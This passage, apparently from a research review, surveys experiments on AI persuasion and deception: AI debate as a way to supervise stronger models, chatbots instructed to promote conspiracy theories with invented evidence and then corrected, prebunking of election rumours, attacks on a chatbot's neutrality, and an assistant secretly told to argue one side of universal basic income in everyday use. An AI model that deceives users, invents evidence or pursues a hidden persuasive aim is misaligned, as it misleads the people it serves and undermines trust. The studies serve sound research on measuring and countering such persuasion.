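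Even if both chatbots reached the same person, a correction might not settle the matter. The chatbot promoting the conspiracy theory could claim that the one debunking it was part of the cover-up. Conspiracy theories already include this reply, and an undecided person has no quick way to disprove it.

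## Two AI debaters, one right and one wrong, before a human judge

In an AI debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers to the same question, and a judge decides which is right. These debates are as close as published experiments come to a head-to-head contest, because one person hears both sides before deciding. In two recent studies, human judges who began with the right answer were much less likely to give it up when a second AI defended it. But the AIs in these studies differed only in which answer they defended, and neither had to be honest.

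### A way to supervise stronger AI

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AIs that know more than they do. Developers train AIs partly on human ratings of their answers, and these ratings become unreliable when raters can't tell good answers from bad ones. In a debate, each AI has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so a judge may be able to pick the right answer even if they couldn't work it out alone. The proposal assumes that a lie is easier to refute than to tell convincingly. If that also holds for political claims, a deceptive campaign chatbot should persuade fewer voters when they also hear an honest opponent's chatbot.

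Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one assigned answer. The answer is right half the time, and the judge can ask questions, but nobody contradicts the AI. Most of the persuasion experiments described so far resemble consultancy.

Carro and colleagues recount that short debates at first failed to help judges answer hard questions about a text they could not read in full. But in 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges when only the debaters could see the text, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further.

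### How a debate runs

Rahman and colleagues ran each of their debates in the same order:

1. The judge read a claim, marked it true or false, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
2. One debater argued that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The judge then commented or put a question to either of them.
3. The debaters answered the judge and attacked each other's arguments, and the judge responded again.
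4. The debaters made their closing arguments.
5. The judge marked the claim true or false a second time, rated their confidence again, and explained the decision in writing.

Sessions with a single adviser followed the same steps but without the opponent. Both kinds of session took about 11 minutes on average. The AIs could cite sources, but the judges had to decide from the arguments alone.

### Claims about COVID-19

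OpenAI's GPT-4o played both debaters and the single adviser. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. The researchers chose claims whose truth was hard to guess from the wording and whose false versions sounded plausible.

The judges were 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. The judges completed 448 sessions of each kind.

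| Judges | Format | Correct before (percent) | Correct after (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Debate | 63.2 | 70.1 |
| | Single adviser | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2 | 71.1 |
| | Single adviser | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0 | 69.0 |
| | Single adviser | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Rahman and colleagues report that mainstream judges' final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after a debate than after a session with a single adviser (71.1 versus 55.9 percent). For sceptical judges, the difference was 4.7 points. Both groups improved by about 7 points during a debate. Mainstream judges seem to have benefited more only because they did so badly with a single adviser.

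The sceptics gained as much from debate as everyone else, which is encouraging for political uses because attitudes to COVID-19 in the United States are closely tied to party. But the claims were mostly narrower than the beliefs that divided the two groups. Someone who distrusts vaccines has no obvious stake in whether men produce more antibodies than women, and the two groups were about equally accurate before the debates began.

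### What an opponent changed

A single adviser barely changed average accuracy because large gains from right advisers and large losses from wrong ones cancelled out. The published figures imply that a right adviser raised accuracy from about 62 to 84 percent, while a wrong one lowered it from about 61 to 37 percent. Accuracy after debate was 70 percent, which was better than with an adviser that might be right or wrong but worse than with one that was always right. This means an honest campaign would still do best if voters heard only its own chatbot.

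Of the judges who began with the right answer and then heard from an AI adviser that was wrong, only 49.3 percent kept their answer. The share was 39.5 percent among mainstream judges and 60.9 percent among sceptics, perhaps because the sceptics were less inclined to defer to an AI that cited studies.

The same figures can be used to calculate how often each AI won over judges who started on the other side. The table counts sessions rather than judges because each judge took part in several.

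| AI | Success alone | Success against an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI, with judges who began wrong | 75 percent (62 of 83) | 45 percent (74 of 165) |
| Wrong AI, with judges who began right | 51 percent (71 of 140) | 15 percent (43 of 283) |

Having an opponent made both AIs less persuasive, but it hurt the wrong one more. The right AI succeeded about one and a half times as often as the wrong one when each advised alone, and three times as often in a debate. The wrong AI may not have caused all of its few successes, because people sometimes change their minds simply because someone asks them to think again. About 10 percent of judges who began with the right answer abandoned it even when a single adviser agreed with them.

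This is the best available evidence that competition favours the debater who is right. It also suggests that experiments with only one persuader can make a false message look more persuasive than it would be against a capable opponent.

Adding an opponent mainly kept judges who were already right from changing their minds. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 22.9 percent of all sessions with a single adviser and 8.6 percent of all debates. They went from wrong to right in about 15 percent of both. If voters responded in the same way, adding an honest chatbot to a conversation with a deceptive one would mostly help people who already had the facts right.

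The comparison between the formats has a serious weakness, because the researchers did not assign judges to them at random. All 68 judges met the single adviser first. The researchers then invited 51 of them to judge debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges knew no more about the claims, as their starting accuracy shows, but they may have been better at weighing arguments, and they had already practised. Some of the apparent benefit of debate may therefore come from the choice of judges. That choice matters less for comparing the two AIs within a debate, because the same judges heard both, though less careful judges might have favoured the right AI by a smaller margin.

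Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 in debates and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with a single adviser. After hearing only one side, judges did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always stating 50 percent confidence.

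The debaters mostly challenged each other with conflicting evidence. Two AI models labelled the arguments, and both found this tactic in about 67 percent of cases for debaters, compared with 43 to 56 percent for single advisers. Debaters pointed out contradictions or fallacies in only 7 or 8 percent of cases. Judges therefore spent much of their time weighing one cited study against another without being able to read either, as voters would if two chatbots quoted conflicting statistics about crime.

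### Less familiar subjects

Carro and colleagues published a similar comparison in October 2026, using subjects on which few people have strong views, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and the 3D printing of human organs. The debaters were two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which were given no sources. In each of three rounds, both wrote up to 100 words without seeing the other's text for that round. The judges read the finished debate and could not ask questions, although people with a single adviser could.

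The study had 507 human participants across five experiments. The main debate result comes from 92 of them and the single-adviser result from 80, each of whom took part in one session.

| Format | Correct before (percent) | Correct after (percent) | Went from right to wrong | Went from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 |
| Single adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 |

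As with the COVID-19 claims, debate barely changed how many people corrected a wrong answer, but it prevented most switches from a right answer to a wrong one. This is useful support for the earlier result because each participant judged only one session and the researchers had not picked the debate judges for thoughtfulness.

The size of the gain is less certain. The debate group started well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve than the other group. With so few people, the nine-point difference in final accuracy could also be due to chance. The difference in how many people abandoned a right answer is much harder to explain by chance.

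A single adviser also raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate. In the debate group, confidence rose from 58 to 68. This suggests that a persuasive chatbot can make people more confident in their opinions without giving them better reasons.

In another of the experiments, participants answered a final question about a related claim that the debaters had not discussed. For example, someone might read a debate about American restrictions on supersonic flight and then answer a question about an accident in 2000. They got 58.4 percent of these questions right, which was not significantly better than guessing. It is therefore unclear whether an honest chatbot that wins an argument about one false claim also protects people from related ones.

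People who discussed a debate in small groups after reading it became more confident but not more accurate. Their confidence rose from 66 to 71, while their accuracy was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it. The same may happen to voters who discuss a chatbot's claims with friends.

### AI judges and uniform groups

Debate helped AI judges much less. When Carro and colleagues had five commercial models judge without a starting belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. One small open model, Google's Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

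The stronger models probably knew most of the facts already, so a debate taught them little and could mislead them. The smaller models also tended to favour whichever argument came first. Without an assigned belief, Gemma was right in 68 percent of debates when the correct side opened and 27 percent when it didn't. These results suggest that simulated voters, though cheaper, would be a poor substitute for real ones in a test of honest and deceptive messaging.

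Carro and colleagues also report a sign, from panels of AI judges, that wrong positions may be more persuasive than right ones. They told some judges to begin with a true belief about the topic and others with a false one, then had the judges discuss the debate with each other. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges who started from the true belief gave up the right answer 25.8 percent of the time, while minority judges who started from the false belief switched to the right answer 17.7 percent of the time.

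This is weak evidence about persuasion. The difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, and it reversed in panels that mixed models and personas. The judges given a false belief may also have followed their instructions more rigidly, which would make them less likely to change position without making their arguments any better. In the human discussion groups, about as many people moved towards the right answer as away from it.

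### Debaters who argue against their own views

A debater that defends a wrong answer may believe it, so it isn't necessarily lying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tried to separate lying from being wrong by using questions with no right answer. Most were moral dilemmas, and some were disputed questions such as whether advanced AI threatens humanity.

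To measure the views of four models, Carro and colleagues asked each question five times, asked it again in different words, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. The models then debated each other, sometimes defending their own view and sometimes the opposite one. All four had a higher success rating when they argued for what they appeared to believe. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that it is hard to lie convincingly.

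The judge, however, was another AI, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rather than a person. It picked the same side of a question about 85 percent of the time, whichever models were debating, so its own leanings probably determined many results. The debaters may have shared those leanings, since developers train their models on much of the same material. If so, a model arguing for its own view would often have been arguing for the judge's view too, which would have given it an advantage even if sincerity made no difference.

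A second AI, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without being told which ones matched the models' views. It rated the arguments that went against those views as clearer and more relevant, which is some evidence against the idea that insincerity makes a model argue badly. Given this result and the mixed results for sincere and insincere human advisers in the quizzes by Jones and colleagues, there is little reason to expect that clumsy arguments would reveal a deceptive chatbot.

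In the 2025 experiments, when one debater could read the other's latest argument before replying, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models. If human voters have a similar bias, a deceptive campaign could gain an advantage by reaching them after its honest rival.

### How closely a debate resembles a campaign

Rahman and colleagues told both debaters that winning mattered more than "absolute honesty". Carro and colleagues told both to defend their side even if it conflicted with what they knew, and never to concede. The debater with the correct answer could therefore exaggerate or invent evidence, and the debater with the wrong answer could build its case from true but selective facts. Neither study reports how many of the debaters' claims were false.

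Several features of the debates probably helped the correct debater more than an election would. Every question had an answer the researchers could check, so the correct debater usually had better evidence. Carro and colleagues avoided politically divisive subjects partly because many have no checkable answer.

Equal turns also help the debater who is right, because they limit how many false claims the other can make before getting a reply. A campaign chatbot has no such limit, and the voter may never hear a reply from the other side.

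The judges also had a different aim from most voters. Their task was to find the right answer, and they had to read both sides to complete it. The studies paid people for taking part and describe no bonus for accuracy, but the judges had no candidate they wanted to win, and neither debater represented a party.

Carro and colleagues also handicapped the wrong debater. To keep the two sides clearly apart, they made it argue from a sweeping false belief about the subject, which is easier to disprove than what a campaign would choose if it wanted to lie. In the debate on supersonic aircraft, for example, it had to maintain that nobody had ever built a reliable one, while its opponent could cite Concorde, which carried paying passengers for decades.

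Other features helped the wrong side. Both teams chose false statements that sounded plausible, and the judges could not look anything up. Rahman and colleagues also gave the debaters both reliable and misleading websites, so the wrong debater had published material to cite. That may have made its case more credible, but a debater that relies on existing sources has less need to invent statistics that suit its case, and the ability to invent them could be a deceptive chatbot's greatest advantage.

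The debates probably favored the correct AI more than a political contest would, so its three-to-one advantage likely overstates how well an honest chatbot would do against a lying one. Testing this would require adapting the format to voters.

The right debater also did not have to admit the weak points in its own case, which is the main disadvantage of being honest. One of the published COVID-19 debates shows how much such an admission can hurt a debater. It was about the claim that men often have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure to the virus, which the dataset labelled false. The debater arguing that it was false conceded that men may produce more antibodies at first, but said that women's last longer. The judge began 53 percent confident that the claim was false and ended 78 percent confident that it was true, giving the concession as one of the reasons. The label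 is open to question, since both debaters accepted the main fact. But an honest political chatbot would have to make such concessions all the time, which a deceptive opponent would never have to do.

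## Corrections, advance warnings and attacks on the chatbot's credibility

In an AI debate, the judge hears both sides in one sitting. Voters more often hear campaigns one after another, with a false claim one week and a correction the next, or a warning about an opponent who has yet to speak. Several experiments also present messages in sequence. In some, an AI corrects an earlier AI's lies or warns people about rumours they are about to read. In others, a written message raises doubts about a chatbot before the conversation starts.

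### Correcting an AI's lies

In the conspiracy-theory studies by Costello and colleagues, everyone who had talked with an AI promoting a conspiracy theory (bunking) then talked with a second AI that corrected the first. The researchers added the correction for ethical reasons, because they had deliberately exposed people to falsehoods. It also shows how people respond to a deceptive AI followed by an accurate one on the same question.

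Participants first read a notice that the AI might have used false or invented information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o. This second AI had the full transcript of the first conversation, including the first AI's hidden instructions, and its task was to identify and rebut each false claim. Afterwards, participants rated the theory a third time.

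| Study | Change after bunking (points) | Change after the correction (points) | Final belief compared with the start (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +13.6 | −19.2 | −5.8 |
| 2 | +11.9 | −15.4 | −3.2 |

The columns do not add up exactly because the researchers adjusted the first one for participants' starting beliefs.

One participant's rating in Study 2 changed much more than the average. This person was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals called "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and rated the theory at 49 out of 100. After GPT-4o supported it with invented evidence, the rating rose to 99. It fell to 10 after the second AI explained that the trails are contrails, which form when water vapour from jet engines condenses. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, and probably few people changed their minds so completely twice in one sitting.

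On average, participants who heard the lies and then the correction ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start, but the lies may still have had a lasting effect on their belief. Participants who heard only the debunking AI finished about 12 points below their starting belief in Study 1 and 13 points below in Study 2, a drop 6 to 10 points larger than among those who heard the lies and then the correction. This comparison is rough, because the correcting AI had to rebut particular claims, while the debunking AI could use any argument against the theory.

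Besides the researchers' authority to say that the first AI might have lied, the correction had other advantages that a rival campaign would lack. The second AI could read a private conversation and answer the exact claims that had persuaded the person. It did so within minutes, before the person had repeated the claims to friends or heard them again elsewhere, and the first AI had no chance to defend its evidence. Some participants may have lowered their ratings simply because they had just confirmed that they had probably heard false claims, and a lower rating seemed expected.

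The final rating came immediately after the correction, so it cannot show how long the effect lasted. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) cites research in the US, Britain and Canada in which the effects of fact-checks on false beliefs about COVID-19 disappeared within weeks.

A second conversation might also make people lose faith in the first AI and return to their original opinion, whatever that AI had said. To check this, Costello and colleagues gave the corrective conversation to both groups in Study 4. It reversed the effect of bunking but preserved the effect of debunking, so people were not simply returning to their original opinion. However, the paper describes the written notice about deception only for the bunking group, so the check may not show what would happen if someone falsely told people that an honest AI had deceived them.

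Study 4 also suggests that the correcting AI need not be as advanced as the one it corrects. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 had raised belief by 16 to 23 points, and GPT-4o, a much older model, reversed the effect. An honest campaign with a less advanced chatbot might do the same if it knew what its opponent had said and could reach the voter afterwards, but it would seldom know what had been said or which voter had heard it.

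### Warning people about election rumours

Prebunking means refuting a false claim before people encounter it, to help them resist it. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written prebunking on 5,432 registered American voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election.

The researchers used GPT-4o to write warnings about two sets of rumours: that non-citizens were voting in Arizona and Nevada in numbers that could change the result, and that voter rolls were full of dead people and of voters supposedly more than 150 years old. Each participant received material on one set, either from a chatbot (about nine in ten people) or in a short article (the rest). The chatbot followed a script and drew on the same text as the article and on facts from the US government's cybersecurity agency. A control group received AI-written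 material about planning when to vote and about the voting rights of people convicted of serious crimes.

Everyone then read two published articles that spread the rumours, and rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed with them. Agreement was 0.32 points lower among people who had received a warning. After people read the articles, agreement rose by about 0.19 points in the control group and fell by about 0.13 in the warned group. The researchers contacted participants again one to three weeks later, after the election. Among the 4,385 who responded, the difference between the groups was 0.20 points.

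These effects are small. Converted to a 100-point scale, the immediate difference is about 3 points, compared with about 12 for debunking a conspiracy theory. One reason is that 31 percent of the people assigned to the chatbot sent it fewer than three messages. When Linegar and colleagues excluded them, along with people who had barely looked at their article, the difference rose to 0.46 points on the study's original scale. That figure is less reliable because people in the control group were slightly more likely to keep chatting, so the exclusions may have made the groups less alike.

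The warnings worked about equally well for supporters of both parties, which is encouraging for honest campaigns. They lowered agreement with the rumours by about 0.3 points in each group, even though Democrats started at about 2.5 and Republicans at about 7. However, the warnings came from a university survey, and Republicans might have trusted them less if a Democratic campaign had sent them.

People who received a warning about one set of rumours also agreed less with the other set, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 points after the election. The warning may have made them more sceptical of fraud claims in general. They also had not read articles promoting the other set just beforehand, which may have contributed.

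Debunking conspiracy theories about one event does not always protect people against theories about another. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, people who discussed the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump with a debunking AI were later less receptive to conspiracy theories about the second attempt. But debunking theories about Charlie Kirk's assassination did not make people less receptive to theories about a later mass shooting. Those two events were less closely related than the two attempts on Trump, which may explain the difference.

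The warnings also raised confidence in the national vote count by 0.16 points out of 10, but this effect was no longer detectable after the election. The election result changed confidence much more, because Republicans trusted the count more once their candidate had won.

The chatbot showed no advantage over the article. In a simple comparison, the article lowered agreement with the rumours by 0.66 points and the chatbot by 0.29, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Only 624 people were in the article groups, so the estimate is imprecise, and the chatbot's figure includes the many people who hardly used it. In the debunking experiments on political violence, a conversation worked much better than a fixed list of information. Responding to a person's own reasons may matter more once they already believe something. For rumours already circulating, an honest campaign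 might do as well with a short article, which costs less and is easier for outsiders to check.

A campaign would find it harder to prepare for a deceptive chatbot. Linegar and colleagues knew which rumours participants would read, and they gave GPT-4o articles endorsing those rumours to use when writing the warnings. If a chatbot invented a different statistic for each voter, a campaign would not know which claim to refute in advance. The published articles also could not adapt to the warning, whereas a chatbot could ask voters what they had heard and argue against that.

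### Speaking first or last

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested both a warning and a correction in two experiments with 1,223 participants. In the first experiment, people read a one-sided article, written mainly by ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. Some first read a passage explaining that AI-written text can be biased or false. The passage lowered their trust in AI, but neither it nor ChatGPT's usual disclaimer that it can make mistakes significantly reduced the article's influence on people's answers to questions about the economy.

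In the second experiment, a correction after the misleading article reduced its influence, but only the warning and the correction together removed it entirely. The correction's apparent advantage over the warning may come from its content rather than its timing, since it addressed what the article said while the warning discussed AI in general. The Caltech result supports this explanation, because the warnings there addressed specific rumours and worked even though they came first.

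Research on ordinary misinformation has found at most a slight advantage for corrections over advance warnings. In experiments in four EU countries, *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks* found that corrections did slightly better on some measures. Here too, the messages differed in content as well as timing. They also came immediately before or after the misinformation, which may have exaggerated their effects, whereas in an election a voter may hear the correction weeks after the lie.

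### Calling the chatbot biased

Instead of answering an opponent's claims, a campaign can try to persuade voters to distrust whoever is making them. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this on 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026.

Participants held at least one of six beliefs about economics that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. Each discussed one of these beliefs in three rounds with ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers told the chatbot to persuade people of the economists' view while remaining truthful, and not to invent evidence. It was therefore fairly close to an honest persuader, although they also told it to choose its arguments, tone and style for maximum effect.

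Before the conversation, participants saw one of three messages or none at all. The table shows how much their agreement with the mistaken belief then dropped, measured on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement (points) | Loss of persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| AI may be biased, with no direction given | Not significantly different | None detected |
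| ChatGPT's training data favours the other party | 0.93 | 23 percent |
| The same, plus its chief executive's links to the other party | 0.86 | 28 percent |

The 95 percent interval for the strongest message runs from 16 to 40 percent. It also reduced the share of people who completely reversed their opinion, from 34.4 to 22.1 percent. The general notice about bias had no detectable effect, so people seem to have reacted to the suggestion that ChatGPT was working for the other side rather than to the possibility that it was wrong.

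People who saw the strongest message wrote more and argued back more, although DiGiuseppe and Robison had expected that people might stop paying attention or dismiss the chatbot's points without answering them. An honest chatbot can at least respond to counterarguments, but in three rounds it did not regain what it had lost.

The researchers used only true statements and real photographs to avoid deceiving anyone. Republicans read that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats read that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had criticised the Democratic Party. The two groups formed opposite impressions of the same chatbot, and a campaign that deliberately used accurate messages to create such impressions would be paltering.

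A dishonest campaign can therefore weaken an honest chatbot without finding a mistake in what it says. This is much easier than refuting the chatbot, because one message can cast doubt on thousands of conversations. The strongest message also slightly lowered people's trust in AI chatbots generally and their willingness to let AI challenge their opinions again. Some voters might avoid the honest chatbot altogether, which would reduce its effect by more than 28 percent.

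An honest campaign could make the same kind of attack on a deceptive chatbot, with better grounds. The experiment does not show whether such an attack would hurt an honest or a deceptive chatbot more, because every participant talked with a chatbot instructed to be truthful. If people judge a chatbot by the party they think it supports, the attack could hurt both kinds equally.

ChatGPT also had more of a reputation for neutrality to lose than a campaign's own chatbot would. Voters already expect a party's chatbot to favour that party, so they would learn little from an accusation of bias. An openly partisan chatbot may therefore start with the disadvantage that the message created for ChatGPT. General-purpose chatbots, which voters might use to check what both campaigns say, are the most exposed to this kind of attack.

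### Warnings that a chatbot is trying to persuade

An honest persuader is less persuasive if it discloses its aim. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) measured this reduction with 1,500 UK adults. Participants discussed a policy with a chatbot that used the information prompt from the UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. One group saw no label, another saw the label "AI-generated", and a third saw the same label plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions.

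The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with the simple label. Almost everyone already knew they were talking with an AI, so the label added little information. When people also saw the chatbot's purpose and instructions, the effect fell to 6.3 points. Those people also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and were more in favour of penalising the campaign.

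An honest campaign might lose less than this, because it would have no order to hide the attempt to persuade. The instructions that participants read included such an order, and some participants may have reacted to the secrecy. The researchers revealed the purpose, the method and the secrecy together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

The secrecy is unlikely to explain the whole loss, because a warning that did not mention secrecy had a similar effect. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants read a short notice that chatbots can make mistakes, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. The notice reduced the chatbots' effect by 48 percent. In the second experiment, also telling people which side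 the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference.

This is a larger loss than DiGiuseppe and Robison found from accusing ChatGPT of bias, and their general notice surprisingly had no effect. That notice said that bias might remain despite developers' efforts to produce balanced answers, whereas Orchinik and Rand told people that someone might have set the chatbot up to manipulate them. People may be more forgiving of an accidental slant than a deliberate one. The topics also differed, since DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot corrected beliefs about economics, while the others argued about policies and values.

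Neither of the experiments on persuasive purpose compared an honest chatbot with a deceptive one. Orchinik and Rand found that their warning caused no significant fall in general trust in AI, but left its effect on beneficial persuasion to future research. Evidence from other media is mixed. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* found in experiments in the US, Poland and Hong Kong that fact-checks and media-literacy tips can make people more suspicious of true information as well as false. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an analysis of 33 experiments in which advance warnings helped people tell reliable from unreliable information without making them distrust everything, but adds that this evidence comes mainly from static media.

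If a warning halves the effect of every chatbot, it protects voters from manipulation but gives the honest side no advantage. The honest side could lose out if each campaign chooses what to disclose. In the UK experiment, a campaign that disclosed its chatbot's purpose would have moved opinion by about 6 points, and one that hid it by about 13. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required developers to ensure that people know when they are talking with an AI, but that kind of disclosure made no difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that any rule on disclosing a chatbot's purpose should be binding and open to audit, because a campaign could otherwise lie about the purpose too.

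### Order, source and right of reply

The table compares the three main experiments as exchanges between opposing sides.

| Experiment | First message | Second message | Who vouched for the challenge | Reply to the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | AI promotes a conspiracy theory | AI corrects the false claims | Researchers, who disclosed that the first AI may have lied | None |
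| Linegar and colleagues | AI warns about false rumours | Published articles spread the rumours | Researchers, through their survey | None, as the articles were already written |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Message calls ChatGPT biased | ChatGPT argues truthfully | Researchers, through their survey | ChatGPT could answer the participant but did not know about the message |

The truthful AI spoke last in both the first and third experiments. In one, it spoke after a notice discrediting its opponent and reversed the opponent's effect. In the other, a message discrediting the truthful AI came first, and its own effect shrank by more than a quarter. Which AI people have learned to distrust may therefore matter more than which one speaks last, although the experiments also differed in subject and in many other ways.

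In all three, university researchers with no candidate to promote presented the challenge in a survey. If a rival party made the challenge instead, voters' distrust of that party would probably weaken both honest corrections and dishonest attacks on a chatbot's neutrality.

A right of reply could also help either an honest or a deceptive chatbot. An honest chatbot that knew about the attack on Altman could point out that Altman has given money to help politicians in both parties. A deceptive chatbot could answer a correction by inventing another study.

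## Eight weeks of covert persuasion in ordinary chatbot use

In almost all the experiments described so far, researchers paid people to discuss a political subject with a persuader. People who use an assistant for recipes and work emails may not discuss politics with it at all. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, published in November 2026, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested an assistant that argued against its users' opinions only when the subject came up naturally. It hardly changed their views, while one openly persuasive conversation changed other participants' views about ten times as much.

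### An assistant with a hidden purpose

A recent example of the risk that concerned Velez and colleagues came in May 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about baseball and sinus treatments. A company could steer its users less conspicuously by adding a few lines to the hidden instructions its chatbot follows in every conversation.

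To test this, the researchers built their own assistant, with web search, voice and a daily news digest. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email and paid them to use it for four weeks, on tasks such as planning trips, so they would get used to it and come to trust it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

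| Group | People | Assistant for the next eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | 1,422 | Told to argue against the user's view of universal basic income | About autumn |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | About autumn |
| Open | 632 | Unmodified | Argued against the person's view of universal basic income |

Universal basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs, money and automation, so the assistant should have had many chances to bring it up. The assistant had hidden instructions to add one or two sentences for its side when a conversation touched on such subjects, at most once per conversation, and to leave basic income out if it didn't fit.

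The final survey measured opinion with three questions, and 2,566 people answered it. The table gives the shifts in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers vary. The last column treats support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes vote in a hypothetical referendum.

| Persuasion | Shift in opinion (standard deviations) | Shift in votes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks, covert | 0.034 | 1 |
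| One conversation, open | 0.36 | 21 |

The effect of covert persuasion is barely distinguishable from zero. Its 95 percent interval runs from zero to 0.069, and none of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment showed an effect.

### Low exposure and weak messages

The simplest explanation is that many people never heard the argument. After five weeks, the assistant had mentioned basic income to only a third of the covert group. The researchers then put an economics story in everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60 percent by the end. Basic income came up in only about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations.

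Low exposure explains only part of the result. By a stricter count, which required the assistant to argue its assigned side and not just mention the subject, about half of those who answered the final survey had received the treatment. If the instruction had no effect on the other half, the opinions of those who heard the argument would have moved by about 0.068 standard deviations. That is twice the average for the whole group but less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

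Weak messages could explain the rest of the gap. The median covert conversation had 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. When the assistant argued against basic income, it often acknowledged the benefits first. The covert effect was larger among opponents of the policy, with whom the assistant argued for it (0.057), than among supporters (0.022), although the open conversation moved supporters more.

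An earlier pilot on the same platform suggests that an assistant with a hidden purpose can still be persuasive. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had a secret instruction either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give both sides. The one-sided version shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. In this pilot, the subject was certain to come up, and the assistant could argue at length.

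Velez and colleagues also checked whether people who heard more arguments were persuaded more. They used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings the assistant would get. The third of people with the most predicted openings later had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, against 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. This is weak evidence that extra conversations make no difference, because even if every conversation had added equally to the effect, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations, too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably.

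Timing may also matter, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect right after it ended, whereas someone in the covert group might have heard the argument weeks earlier. The next table shows how the covert effect varied with how recently people had raised a subject that gave the assistant a chance to persuade them.

| Last opening before the final survey | Effect across the group | Estimated effect on those who heard the argument |
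|---|---|---|
| Any time or never | 0.034 | 0.068 |
| Within seven days | 0.059 | 0.087 |
| Within 24 hours | 0.099 | 0.14 |

These groups depended on what people chose to talk about, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it is what we would expect if the effect faded quickly. The open conversation's effect may have faded too. In the UK policy experiments, about 40 percent of a conversation's effect remained after a month, and a similar decline here would reduce it from 0.36 to about 0.14. The ten-to-one ratio therefore probably exaggerates the lasting difference between the two kinds of persuasion. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later that could have tested this, but they cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

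### What was deceptive

The covert assistant gave users the false impression that it was a neutral helper while it tried to change their minds. By the definitions used here, that makes it a deceptive persuader, even if everything it said about basic income was true. The deception was milder than it would be from a company, because participants had agreed to join a study and knew they might see persuasive material.

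The hidden instruction was to make the case for the assistant's side. It included no requirement to be truthful and no permission to invent evidence. A second AI removed some passages that seemed forced in the conversation, but it did not check whether they were true. The researchers did not report how accurate the claims were.

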